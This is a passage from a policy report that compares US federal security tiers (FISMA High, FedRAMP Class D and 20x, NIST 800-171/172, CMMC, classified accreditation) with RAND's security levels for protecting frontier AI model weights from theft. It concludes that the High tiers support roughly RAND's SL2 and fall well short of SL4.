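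Tailoring can also add protection. Two institutes could each keep a copy of the same model on a High system and remove the 35 availability controls. The first might add nothing, while the second adds two-person approval, one-way data transfer, exfiltration tests and red team exercises. Both can call their systems FISMA High and receive an ATO, but the model would be much harder to steal from the second. Anyone who wants to compare them has to read their security plans.

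### Extra protection for high-value assets

Agencies can use existing guidance for some additions. For example, the baselines leave out insider threats, but the *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence explain how controls in the catalogue apply to insiders. The overlays are based on Revision 4, so an agency that uses them now has to match them to the current catalogue.

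The High Value Asset (HVA) programme, which began in 2015, is the main civilian effort to strengthen important systems. OMB's *M-19-03* (2018) sets out its policy. An agency may designate a system as a high-value asset if the agency can't perform its essential functions without it, if the system is critical to the security of civilian government as a whole, or if the system's information is of high value "to the Government or its adversaries". Frontier weights would fit the last description well. Under this test, unlike under FIPS 199, a system can qualify because of how much an attacker would want its information.

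Designation as a high-value asset brings some compulsory duties. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, publishes them in *BOD 18-02*, a binding directive from May 2018. Every covered agency must submit a ranked list of its high-value assets and review it each quarter. OMB and the department then select some assets for assessment. The assessors review the system's design and try to break in, using methods meant to resemble those of advanced attackers. The agency may not restrict the timing or scope of the assessment.

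These tests could reveal far more about the weights server than a check of each control against the agency's own policy, but an agency can designate an asset and never be selected for an assessment. After an assessment, the agency has 30 days to fix major or critical weaknesses. If it can't, it may submit a plan that allows up to a year, which is as long as RAND gives an ordinary operation by a leading state (OC4). The directive requires the agency to fix the weaknesses that assessors find, but not to show that a state's best hackers would fail.

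CISA's *High Value Asset Control Overlay* (2021) gives more detailed advice. It contains 126 controls and enhancements, and the largest group, with 20, covers system and communications protection. CISA chose the 126 using threat intelligence and the results of more than 50 assessments since the first version in 2017. They are meant to make attacks harder, limit the damage when an attack succeeds, and stop intruders moving from one part of a network to another.

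The overlay sets many of the values that the catalogue leaves open. At least two people must approve each new account, and temporary accounts expire within 12 hours. The agency reviews privileged accounts every quarter and bans shared ones. The system must also enforce access rules itself rather than inherit that control from elsewhere. For AC-4, CISA recommends rules that specify which machines may communicate, and through which protocols and ports. These rules are much stricter than a firewall that blocks a list of addresses, but they do not cap how much data can leave through an approved connection.

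CISA also recommends AC-3(9), controlled release, which no baseline selects. Before the institute sent weights to another organization, it would check that the recipient could protect them equally well. CISA suggests doing this through inspections and agreements, and wants the recipient to provide a current, signed ATO. The institute would learn more from the inspection than from the ATO, which shows only that the recipient's own official accepted the risk.

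The overlay's short discussion of AI is mostly about attackers who corrupt training data. It mentions that open development may help hostile groups obtain AI resources, but treats AI's risks as similar to those of other federal technology. CISA wrote it before frontier weights were an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. An institute would have to add its own measures to protect an enormous file in constant use.

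The overlay was always voluntary, and its standing is now weaker. The web page for CISA's *High Value Asset Control Overlay* carries a notice that archived content may not reflect current policy. The binding directive, BOD 18-02, seems to remain in force. In August 2025, CISA's list of directives marked several older ones as revoked, but not BOD 18-02. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that changes how quickly agencies must install security updates, and presented it as an improvement on two other directives.

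Neither the HVA directive nor the overlay applies to national security systems. If the government classified the weights, the separate rules for classified systems would apply to the institute instead of the HVA programme and FISMA High.

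## FedRAMP High and its 2026 replacement, Class D

An agency can rent access to a frontier model through a company's cloud without holding the model's weights. FedRAMP, a programme of the General Services Administration, certifies commercial cloud services for agency use. In 2026 it renamed its strictest tier from High to Class D.

FISMA High applies to an agency's own system, while FedRAMP's tiers apply to a commercial service that the agency uses as one component of that system. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, the rules for federal systems normally apply to the service itself only if the government built it or hired the provider to run it on the government's behalf.

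### One certificate, many decisions

A FedRAMP certificate covers one cloud offering, such as a chatbot that a company sells to agencies, rather than everything the company runs. To get Class D, a provider needs an agency sponsor and an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes. The sponsor reviews the service and grants its own ATO. FedRAMP then checks that the package is complete and certifies the service. After that, the sponsor has the same role as any other customer, and an assessor normally reexamines the service every year.

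Other agencies can reuse the package, but each agency's authorizing official still has to decide whether to accept the risk, because FedRAMP doesn't grant ATOs or accept risk on an agency's behalf. A FedRAMP certificate records that officials have enough information to make that decision, while an ATO records that an official accepted the risk. The certificate is therefore even less of a claim than an ATO about which attackers a system can withstand.

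Many people misunderstood what a FedRAMP "authorization" meant. When FedRAMP proposed new names for its approvals, it described providers who believed that an authorization let any agency start using their service at once. It also described agency security officials who assumed that somebody else was overseeing a service, sometimes without reading the package.

### What FedRAMP adds to NIST's High baseline

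The established kind of certification is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalogue. For Rev5 Class D, FedRAMP (2026) lists 409 controls and enhancements that a provider must address. The list contains 369 of the 370 items in NIST's High baseline and adds 40 more. The omitted item, CA-5, requires a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. FedRAMP's 2026 rules replace those lists with separate rules for handling vulnerabilities.

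Three of the 40 additions are controls against theft that NIST left out of its own baselines: SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration, SI-4(18) on covert exfiltration, and CA-8(2), which adds red team exercises to the independent penetration testing that NIST already requires at High. Several others would also help:

- **AC-4(21)** separates different flows of information.
- **CM-14** blocks the installation of software that lacks an approved digital signature.
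- **IR-4(6)** extends incident handling to insider threats.
- **PS-3(3)** adds screening for people who handle specially protected information.
- **SA-9(5)** restricts where outside services may process and store data.
- **SI-4(19)** adds monitoring of individuals who pose a higher risk.

On paper, a Rev5 Class D service has better defenses against theft than a FISMA High system with no additions. It still lacks several controls that would make stealing weights harder, including two-person approval (AC-3(2)), human review of outgoing information (AC-4(9)), and a search for covert channels (SC-31).

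FedRAMP also reduces the variation that NIST's blanks allow. Providers must follow FedRAMP's guidance when filling in every blank and record the values they use. Two Class D services should therefore be more alike than two FISMA High systems whose agencies chose their own values. They can still differ because providers may tailor controls to put more or less weight on confidentiality, integrity or availability.

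FedRAMP has a separate rule on validated cryptographic modules, which are encryption products that have passed tests against the federal standard. Validation is good evidence that a product encrypts data correctly, but much weaker evidence that a thief can't copy the weights while they are decrypted for use.

Under the older process, providers also submitted monitoring documents every month. The 2026 rules switch to quarterly reports and reviews, according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026). Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* explains that FedRAMP had criticized the monthly system as little more than periodic vulnerability scanning. The new reports must list incidents, major changes, and the vulnerabilities a provider has accepted.

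FedRAMP used to give providers an hour to report any security incident. A Class D provider now has 15 minutes to make its first report of an incident in the top three of five severity ratings. Providers in lower classes have up to a business day to report minor incidents.

### What a Class D service may still do

A service can satisfy the Rev5 list even if its customers share hardware. AC-4(21) allows either physical or logical separation, so software alone may separate one customer's data from another's. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software could move from a commercial account into the part of the service that an agency uses.

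The service can also stay connected to the internet. The list requires it to block traffic by default and manage its connections, but doesn't require hardware that passes data in only one direction. A chatbot has to be connected so that people can reach it.

The list doesn't bar foreign nationals from working on the service. It requires screening but leaves out PS-3(4), the catalogue's separate enhancement on citizenship. An agency that wants only US citizens to administer a service has to arrange that with the provider.

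FedRAMP High requires the physical protections of a well-run commercial data center, such as controlled entrances, alarms and visitor records. It does not require a separate building or shielding against electromagnetic spying (PE-19). Some providers run their equipment in someone else's facility, and FedRAMP's draft definitions for its future rules explicitly cover that arrangement.

FedRAMP deliberately does not require a service to have its own building, employ cleared staff or stay off the internet. It exists so that agencies can buy commercial services, and a service that did all three would no longer be an ordinary commercial product. Class D also does not cover systems that process classified information.

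### Four classes instead of three levels

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24, 2026 and announced them the next day in *Propelling Change* (2026). The rules replace "authorization" with "certification" to distinguish FedRAMP's decision from an agency's ATO. They also replace Low, Moderate and High with four lettered classes. An earlier proposal would have created two separate labels with six numbered levels each. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* notes that FedRAMP chose letters partly to avoid confusion with the Defense Department's numbered Impact Levels.

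The rules also open 20x, a newer kind of certification, to providers in general. It relies mainly on measured results, whereas Rev5 relies mainly on documented plans. Under 20x, a provider reports on Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of the results its security should achieve, and sets up automated checks of whether it achieves them.

| Class | Old label | Adequate for | Automated checks per indicator (20x) | History of results (20x) |
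|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Pilots, testing and negligible-risk uses | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems | At least 1, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | At least 2 | 6 months |
| D | High | Most unclassified systems at any impact level | At least 4 | 18 months |

FedRAMP warns agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for impact levels. An agency may use a Class C service in some high-impact systems if it adds its own protections.

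FedRAMP is phasing in the change over about two and a half years:

- **July 4, 2026:** new 20x certifications follow the new rules, and Rev5 providers may adopt them early.
- **January 1, 2027:** the rules become mandatory for everyone, though some providers have until their next independent assessment to comply.
- **June 11, 2027:** FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications.
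- **February 1, 2028:** the last grace periods end, and services that don't comply lose their certification.
- **December 31, 2028:** existing Rev5 certifications are due to end.

The last two dates come from *Time for a Change* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The final date is less definite in FedRAMP's own preview of the rules, where FedRAMP promised to maintain existing Rev5 certifications until at least the end of 2028.

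Nobody can yet get a 20x certificate at Class D. FedRAMP planned a pilot for the first half of fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* set an application window for early December. On November 16 FedRAMP postponed the pilot until January 2027, according to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), by the security firm Lazarus Alliance. Phase 4 will now last until at least June 2027, and FedRAMP expects to announce a new timetable by mid-December.

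FedRAMP stops taking Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and plans to put the permanent 20x requirements for Class D in its 2027 rules. If FedRAMP publishes those rules late, new services might temporarily have no way to apply for Class D outside the pilot. Every current Class D service has a Rev5 certificate.

### Whether Class D still means a list of controls

An outsider who learns that a service has Rev5 Class D can look up the 409 items and know that the provider had to address each of them, but may not know how well it did so.

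20x has much less to look up. FedRAMP's May 2026 preview had 46 indicators, down from 60, because FedRAMP turned ten into ordinary rules and merged or removed four others. More than 150 rules also apply, many of them about reporting and procedure. The indicators are still linked to NIST's catalogue, since FedRAMP originally designed them as a summary of its controls, but providers largely choose and justify their own methods. For example, two services could satisfy the indicator on restricting network traffic with quite different restrictions.

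FedRAMP wants 20x Class D to offer more assurance than Rev5 Class D. It has proposed new indicators on automation and availability, and a new group of indicators on foreign ownership, control or influence. A provider would first have to keep a Class C certificate for six months without FedRAMP ordering it to correct anything. FedRAMP expects few commercial services to make the investment.

These plans are still changing, sometimes becoming less strict. The first proposal required a Class D service to run on Class D infrastructure, but a later draft also allowed Class C, according to Lazarus Alliance. The same draft would have providers track foreign ownership and let each agency decide what is acceptable. That provision concerns who controls the company, so it would not settle whether foreign nationals may administer the service.

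How to compare a Class D service with RAND's scale therefore depends on whether its certificate is Rev5 or 20x. A reader can compare a Rev5 certificate with RAND's benchmarks item by item, but a 20x certificate would require reading the Security Decision Record, where the provider explains how it meets each requirement and what risk remains for customers.

### What automated evidence can show

Suppose a provider promises that the machines running its model can send data to only three approved addresses. An engineer opens a fourth to fix a fault and forgets to close it. Under a system of written plans and yearly assessments, the plan still lists three addresses, and customers may not find out about the fourth until the next assessment. An automated check could find it the same day. Intruders often exploit mistakes like this, so catching them sooner improves security.

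The checks are less useful against a thief who sends the weights out through one of the three approved addresses, because the firewall would be working as the provider intended and every check of its settings would pass. Four checks are also not the same as four layers of defense in RAND's sense. They may all measure the same firewall, in which case an attacker who gets past it has nothing else to defeat.

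FedRAMP requires providers to run the checks only "persistently", which it defines to allow irregular timing and interruptions, as long as the provider understands and documents them. It also lets a newer service qualify before it has the 18 months of results, if it has the measuring systems in place and agrees to build up the record.

Automated evidence is therefore better than a written plan at showing whether a provider keeps its defenses as designed. Finding out whether the design would stop a capable attacker requires someone to attack it. The red team exercises on the Rev5 list are closer to such a test, though their value depends on the testers' skill and the time they get.

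According to FedRAMP, its classes show how much information a provider supplies, not how secure its service is, and some companies with excellent security choose Class A or B because the higher classes cost too much. A Class B service could therefore be harder to break into than a Class D one. Davis Wright Tremaine's account nonetheless describes the classes as levels of security. The class is still some evidence of security, though weak, because FedRAMP lets agencies use it as a quick guide to how much a provider has invested.

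### The programme's reasons and its critics

FedRAMP is making the change mainly so that agencies can choose from thousands of services. Rev5 usually required a company to build a separate government version of its product, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. Under 20x, a company can offer agencies its ordinary commercial service. An AI developer could then have one fewer copy of the weights to guard, but agencies and the public could also end up using the same machines, so an attack on the public service would also be an attack on the government's.

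FedRAMP also argues that paperwork was poor evidence, describing a Rev5 certificate as resting "primarily on a review of filed paperwork". *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, supports that criticism. It reported that government reviewers complained in 2024 that one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products lacked detailed security documentation. For years Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected data moving between its servers. FedRAMP approved the product even though the reviewers couldn't vouch for its security. Tony Sager, who spent more than three decades at the National Security Agency, called the result "security theater".

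Automation might not have prevented this. The people reviewing Microsoft already knew they lacked information, and the programme went ahead without it. A machine-readable package can omit the same information, and if a provider won't supply it, FedRAMP can do little beyond requesting corrective action.

Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, raised the further problem that cloud companies pay the assessors who evaluate them. An assessor who fails a client may lose the next contract. The 2026 rules keep this arrangement, though FedRAMP tells assessors to challenge a provider's claims and report disagreements plainly. Dudley also noted that FedRAMP, a very small office, was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. A small office that wants to certify thousands of services will have to put more trust in assessors and automated checks.

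### Which frontier models have certificates, and what the certificates cover

Anthropic offers a frontier model, Fable 5.1, at the High tier. In September 2026 its head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said that the model was available in Claude for Government and that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High can use it", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). Amazon had begun offering the model a week earlier in its US government cloud through Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

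Other well-known services have lower certificates under 20x. In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, Will (2026) listed OpenAI's ChatGPT at Class C and Google's Gemini for Government at Class B, both from the pilot stage. The AI search company Perplexity had just become the first to earn Class C under the full 2026 rules, and Anthropic had started the 20x process. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies in August through ChatGPT Enterprise. A lower class does not mean that a model is less capable or that its weights are less valuable to a thief.

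A high class also doesn't mean that the weights are safe everywhere. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes in the certified boundary whatever is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security. Federal customer data means what agencies put into the service, such as their prompts and documents. The weights don't count as federal customer data because they belong to the developer.

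The machines that run the model handle agency data, so they fall inside the boundary, and the controls that protect the prompts also protect the copy of the weights on those machines. But the developer probably has other copies for research, further training and commercial customers, and a thief can target whichever copy has the weakest protection. The other copies can stay outside the boundary if they don't handle agency data and couldn't affect it. The provider draws the boundary itself, and the assessing firm Schellman confirms that nothing else has to be inside it.

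FedRAMP's incident reporting rule also focuses on agencies' data, requiring a provider to report an incident that exposes or alters that data, or probably will. Copying only the weights might not trigger the rule, although a break-in deep enough to reach them would often endanger agencies' prompts too.

FedRAMP also excludes software that a company supplies for an agency to run on the agency's own systems. If a developer gave its weights to a government institute to run on the institute's servers, the developer's FedRAMP certificate would almost certainly not cover that copy, and the institute would have to secure and authorize its own system.

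## How far FISMA High and FedRAMP High reach on RAND's scale

An agency chooses FISMA High or FedRAMP High because a breach would be severe or catastrophic, so the rating reflects how much protection a system should have. RAND's security levels describe how much protection a system actually has, based on which attackers it would stop.

US regulators similarly class a dam as "high hazard" if its failure would probably kill people downstream. That is a good reason to build the dam well and inspect it often, but the class doesn't guarantee that the dam will survive a big flood, and some high-hazard dams are in poor condition.

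### The premise that would link the two scales

Converting FISMA High into a RAND security level requires two further assumptions. The first is that systems attract stronger attackers when a breach would do more harm, and the second is that the High baseline's controls would stop the attackers drawn to the systems it protects.

Systems with higher impact ratings often attract more capable attackers, but not reliably. A system that runs ventilators in a veterans' hospital rates high because an outage could kill patients, yet a foreign intelligence service has little reason to assign a hundred people to attack it for a year. An embassy's unclassified appointment calendar might rate only moderate but interest the same service a great deal. The pattern fits frontier weights well, because their theft could do severe harm and leading states have good reasons to want them.

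The High baseline falls short of the top of RAND's scale. NIST matches its baselines to the potential harm of a breach, and it lists insiders and advanced persistent threats among the conditions that the baselines do not address. It describes their controls as "state-of-the-practice protection measures", meaning good current practice. RAND thinks the top of its scale requires more. It considers off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles currently incapable of defending an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

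NIST's baselines document opens by quoting a 2017 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. The report concluded that threats to critical infrastructure were growing faster than defenses, so the United States would have to rely heavily on deterrence against its most capable adversaries for at least a decade. NIST presents the baselines as a response to this warning, but does not claim that they close the gap between threats and defenses.

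Meeting a RAND level doesn't guarantee meeting a federal baseline either. A company could keep its only copy of a model on an isolated server that meets SL4 and still fall short of FISMA High, which normally requires an alternate storage site and much other disaster planning. RAND's levels cover only theft, not losses from events such as a fire.

Without the premise, placing the federal tiers on RAND's scale requires comparing them with RAND's levels measure by measure. RAND's own references to federal standards are the natural place to start.

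### Where RAND cites federal standards

At SL3, RAND asks for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements for government contractors, "or equivalent". It also asks for the future implementation of Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a Defense Department contractor programme that was still unfinished in 2024. At SL4, it asks for controls "commensurate with" those of FedRAMP High, though the organization does not necessarily need the certificate.

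RAND's summary tables list 40 measures for SL3, including 800-171 and one other contractor standard, and 41 more for SL4, including FedRAMP High. So meeting one of these standards is not enough to reach the corresponding level. Since each benchmark is a minimum, FedRAMP High's controls are necessary for the SL4 benchmark but far from sufficient.

RAND uses another federal scheme, CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, in the same way. The model has four stages, based on how thoroughly a network checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside. RAND assigns one stage to each level from SL1 to SL4. Reaching the top stage alone does not show that an organization can keep out a foreign intelligence service, because RAND's list for that level also includes guards, isolated machines and a security team of about 100 people.

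Even "necessary" is slightly too strong if it refers to SL4's definition rather than the benchmark. An organization could lack some of FedRAMP High's controls and still be at SL4 if its other defenses would stop most OC4 operations. For example, it could probably lack the disaster recovery controls, since not having backups doesn't make theft easier.

### The contractor standards and their status in 2026

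NIST wrote 800-171 for companies and universities that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own systems. CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. It has to belong to the government or be held on its behalf, so a developer's weights on its own servers would not normally qualify. RAND uses the publication's list of measures but doesn't suggest that the rule applies to those weights.

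NIST derived the requirements in SP 800-171 from its moderate baseline, all of which is also in the High baseline, so an agency that has fully implemented FISMA High has already done nearly everything in 800-171. NIST says the current edition, Revision 3, follows the control catalogue more closely and adds blanks for organizations to fill in. The Defense Department still enforces the 110 requirements of Revision 2.

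SP 800-172, which NIST wrote with advanced persistent threats in mind, adds stricter requirements for CUI associated with a high-value asset or a critical programme. The new edition, Pillitteri and Ross's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), replaced a version from 2021. According to ComplianceForge's *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center*, a vendor's guide, it has 115 requirements, which are drawn from NIST's control catalogue but go beyond the High baseline.

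When NIST set out to address skilled, persistent intruders, it chose controls that its strictest baseline leaves out, which is further evidence against reading FISMA High as protection from states. The enhanced requirements in 800-172 aren't a fixed tier, since Pillitteri and Ross do not expect agencies to select all of them. A contractor that "follows 800-172" may have adopted most of them or only a few.

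CMMC is the Pentagon's system for checking that contractors do what these documents require. Its Level 3 consists of the 110 requirements in 800-171 and 24 from the 2021 edition of 800-172. Level 3 is meant to protect CUI from advanced persistent threats, and government assessors check compliance every three years, according to an account in the trade publication SecurityWeek from before the programme ran into trouble. A contractor must first reach Level 2 and then score at least 80 percent, according to *Recapping CMMC Level 3* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

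The Pentagon's Level 3 requirements are meant to counter "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually refers to state-backed groups. RAND placed them at SL3 because it expected them to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors". That estimate is tentative because RAND was writing before the requirements were final. If the estimate is right, even a perfect Level 3 assessment would not show that a contractor could stop an ordinary state operation.

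Hardly anyone can currently get such an assessment. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the next phase of CMMC, which was due to begin in November. During the suspension, officials may ask contractors only for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* also tells officials to remove Level 3 requirements from open solicitations and existing contracts. The government will still carry out some assessments against 800-171 itself.

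The main complaint was cost, especially for small companies. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for views, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October, its task force had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

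The suspension doesn't directly affect RAND's benchmark, because RAND cites the measures in CMMC Level 3 and not the assessment process. But it leaves developers without an official way to prove that they have those measures. Developers also have to decide which edition of 800-172 to follow. In May, the law firm Wiley advised contractors to start planning for the new edition even though CMMC had not yet adopted it (*Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, 2026).

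### Comparing the measures

The table below compares 20 of RAND's 81 measures for SL3 and SL4 with the two High tiers. "Required" means the tier has essentially the same requirement, "partly" means its requirement is weaker or less specific, and "absent" means a system could meet the tier without the measure. The FISMA column uses the unmodified baseline, as listed by myctrl.tools. The FedRAMP column uses the requirements for a Rev5 Class D certificate, since 20x does not yet offer Class D.

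| Level | Measure in RAND's benchmark | FISMA High | FedRAMP High | What the tiers leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Measures in NIST SP 800-171 | Required | Required | Very little |
| SL3 | Extra measures in CMMC Level 3 | Partly | Partly | Active searches for hidden intruders, among others |
| SL3 | Inventory of all software | Required | Required | Very little |
| SL3 | Frequent checks that nobody has altered the software | Required | Required | A fixed frequency |
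| SL3 | Weights in a few central locations | Partly | Partly | A limit on copies; the operator only has to record where they are |
| SL3 | Machines that hold nothing less sensitive | Partly | Partly | Dedicated hardware; separation by software is enough |
| SL3 | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorized staff | Absent | Absent | The whole measure |
| SL3 | Insider threat programme with screening every six months | Partly | Partly | The programme's details and the six-month interval |
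| SL3 | Elite, well-funded outside attack team with access to the code | Partly | Partly | The team's skill, budget and access |
| SL3 | Two independent security layers | Absent | Absent | The whole measure |
| SL4 | Controls commensurate with FedRAMP High | Partly | Required | FedRAMP's additions, in the case of FISMA High |
| SL4 | Only approved software may run | Required | Required | A thorough security review of each program |
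| SL4 | Physically separate setup for the weights | Partly | Partly | Physical separation; managed connections are enough |
| SL4 | Hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data | Absent | Absent | The whole measure |
| SL4 | Confidential computing, when available | Absent | Absent | The whole measure |
| SL4 | Specialized chips at every external connection | Absent | Absent | The whole measure |
| SL4 | Logs that the hardware makes impossible to edit | Partly | Partly | Hardware enforcement; separate storage and encryption are enough |
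| SL4 | Protection from simple eavesdropping | Partly | Partly | Rules on thin walls and untrusted devices in the same room |
| SL4 | Repeated attempts to smuggle the weights out | Absent | Partly | Continuous automated attempts |
| SL4 | Four independent security layers | Absent | Absent | The whole measure |

Of the 20 measures, FISMA High fully requires four, and seven are absent from it. FedRAMP High fully requires five, and six are absent. The table favours measures that bear directly on theft, so these totals shouldn't be read as scores. Many of the other 61 measures are ordinary good practice, such as staff training and a register of known risks, and the High tiers cover much of that. The choice between "partly" and "absent" is also sometimes a matter of judgment.

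The High tiers do well where RAND asks for careful administration of an ordinary network, sometimes reaching as far as SL4. For example, NIST's moderate baseline already requires that only approved software may run. The tiers do badly where RAND's defense depends on model weights being a huge file that almost nobody needs to read. NIST wrote its controls for documents and databases, which authorized users generally need to read, so it had no reason to stop those users from seeing the contents.

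The omission of independent layers is different, because they would help almost any system. NIST's catalogue includes an enhancement called "defense in depth", PL-8(1), but it isn't in the High baseline. A High system may well have several defenses between the internet and its data, but nothing in the baseline requires any one of them to hold after an intruder has beaten all the others.

### Government clouds

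RAND's remarks on cloud services help check the table. For SL3, RAND wants any cloud network that holds weights to be dedicated to sensitive data, and it gives AWS GovCloud as its example. Amazon runs GovCloud separately from its standard service, for government customers and others with sensitive work, and GovCloud has had FedRAMP High approval for years. If that approval were enough for SL4, RAND could have used GovCloud as an example there.

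RAND's SL4 benchmark requires any cloud provider to give the organization's hardware at least its own room, while FedRAMP High lets customers share a room or even a machine. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4's isolation requirements, though a specially built one might.

Putting weights on GovCloud does not by itself achieve SL3. RAND also calls for the machines that store weights not to be shared with other organizations, which a customer may have to arrange and pay for separately. The customer still has to build the restricted interface and the two layers.

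A private room mainly protects against people who can get near the hardware. In a shared hall, a technician servicing one customer's equipment may be a few steps from another's. An intelligence service that can't break into the network might find it easier to get someone hired as that technician. Starting at SL4, RAND expects such placements to work.

### How fast the weights could leave

The cap on outgoing data is the measure with the clearest numbers. Take a model of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, on a server with a 10-gigabit connection to the outside. With no cap, the time to copy it is:

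8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

That is a little over 13 minutes. A FedRAMP High provider has 15 minutes to first report a serious incident, so the whole model could be stolen before the report was due.

SL4's cap of 5 percent a year works out to about 1.6 kilobytes a second for a model of this size, which is nearly 800,000 times slower than the open connection.

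A thief would seldom be able to use a connection's full capacity without anyone noticing. Using only 1 percent of it, to blend in with normal traffic, the thief would need about 22 hours to copy the file. The thief might also settle for a compressed copy, which according to RAND could be a tenth of the file's size or less.

| Outgoing limit | Full file (1 TB) | Compressed copy (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
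| 10-gigabit connection, no cap | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 percent of that connection | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| SL4 cap of 5 percent a year (50 GB) | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL3 example of 1 percent a year (10 GB) | 100 years | 10 years |

The SL3 example looks stricter but covers only one of RAND's three designs for researchers' access, not every connection.

If a thief can take a full compressed copy in two years, the SL4 cap is too high. An OC4 operation lasts about a year, so it could take half of a compressed copy by using the entire allowance. An OC5 operation lasts for years and could take all of it. Calculating the 5 percent from the compressed size lowers the cap to 5 gigabytes a year, or about 160 bytes a second, so that a full copy again takes 20 years. RAND gives its advice about compression in the SL3 part of its benchmark and does not repeat it for SL4, so an organization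 that reads only the SL4 entry could easily set its cap ten times too high.

Neither FISMA High nor FedRAMP High requires a limit on the amount of outgoing data. The baseline's controls on outgoing traffic, such as AC-4 and SC-7(5), don't set one, and neither does SC-7(10), the exfiltration control that FedRAMP adds.

The closest control in NIST's catalogue is SC-31(2), which limits how much data can pass through covert channels, the unintended routes by which information leaks. Neither FISMA High nor FedRAMP High includes it, and it wouldn't restrict an ordinary approved connection.

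Under AC-4, an agency could cap transfer rates in its information flow policy, but it could also leave a 10-gigabit connection uncapped and still satisfy the control. FISMA High status is therefore no evidence of how long it would take to steal model weights.

### The level that each tier supports

RAND did not grade FISMA High or FedRAMP High, so any placement on its scale is a judgment. On the measures above, **FISMA High supports a claim of roughly SL2**. It requires two-factor login, encryption, controlled entry to the building and independent penetration tests, which make up most of SL2's measures. It leaves open some deadlines that RAND sets in days, such as the one for installing security updates. It also lacks SL2's few AI-specific measures, but RAND considers those less reliable than the rest.

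RAND's and NIST's assumptions about attackers suggest that the federal baselines correspond to SL2, since both SL2 and the baselines exclude insider threats. SL3 is the first level meant to stop a dishonest employee, and an employee with permission to read the weights could copy them from a fully compliant FISMA High system.

**FedRAMP High supports SL2 more firmly and goes part of the way to SL3.** It includes exfiltration tests, red team exercises and procedures for insider incidents. But it still allows authorized staff to read the weights directly and does not require two independent layers, so the certificate alone is not enough to claim SL3.

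Neither FISMA High nor FedRAMP High comes close to supporting SL4. SL4 depends on a physically separate setup and specialized hardware that an agency would have to design in from the start, so adding a few controls would not close the gap.

These placements reflect only what someone can infer from a system's status. The FISMA High placement is generous because it assumes the full baseline, but an agency may have removed controls by tailoring or accepted known weaknesses when it granted the ATO.

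### Systems that are better than their baseline

Someone who runs a FISMA High system might object that judging it by the minimum baseline could badly underestimate its security. NIST expects agencies to add to the baseline where they need to, and a careful agency might already have one-way connections, an excellent security team and a rule that nobody accesses sensitive data alone.

The objection is correct about individual systems. Some FISMA High systems are probably at SL3, and one might be at SL4. But the evidence for a higher level would be the one-way connections and the security team, rather than the FISMA High status, which a less careful agency's system would also have.

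RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another. A well-run agency might have excellent network defenses but check its staff only when it hires them. An intelligence service that can't get through the firewall could then try to recruit an employee who has debts. Strong network defenses make this approach more attractive by making a network attack harder.

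An agency that wants to claim SL3 for its system could make the case directly by showing how the interface stops researchers from copying the weights, where every copy is, and what the two independent layers are. It would then have skilled outsiders test each layer separately, as RAND recommends. The FISMA High paperwork would save some work on routine parts of the case, such as software inventories and account management. The agency could take many of the missing controls from 800-172 instead of devising its own.

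## What accreditation of a classified network requires

An agency that finds FISMA High too weak for frontier weights might consider a classified network instead. It would have to choose which kind, because the government has no single "classified" tier.

Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage its disclosure would do to national security. FISMA ratings are also based on potential harm. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a separate restriction, mainly on material that could reveal intelligence sources and methods. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance can see it only if an agency admits them to the particular compartment. TS/SCI material carries both restrictions.

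Secret and TS/SCI material are normally kept on different networks, in different kinds of room. The most common secure room is the Defense Department's "open storage area", according to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a guest article for the Security Industry Association by a facilities manager at Honeywell Aerospace. An open storage area has reinforced walls, heavy doors and alarms, and holds classified material that is not SCI. SCI belongs in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), which has to meet stricter standards.

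The room and the computers in it need separate approvals. An accrediting official approves the SCIF, and an authorizing official approves the system. Government documents abbreviate both titles to "AO", so they are easy to confuse. A company that has built a SCIF still may not use a computer there until the authorizing official approves the system.

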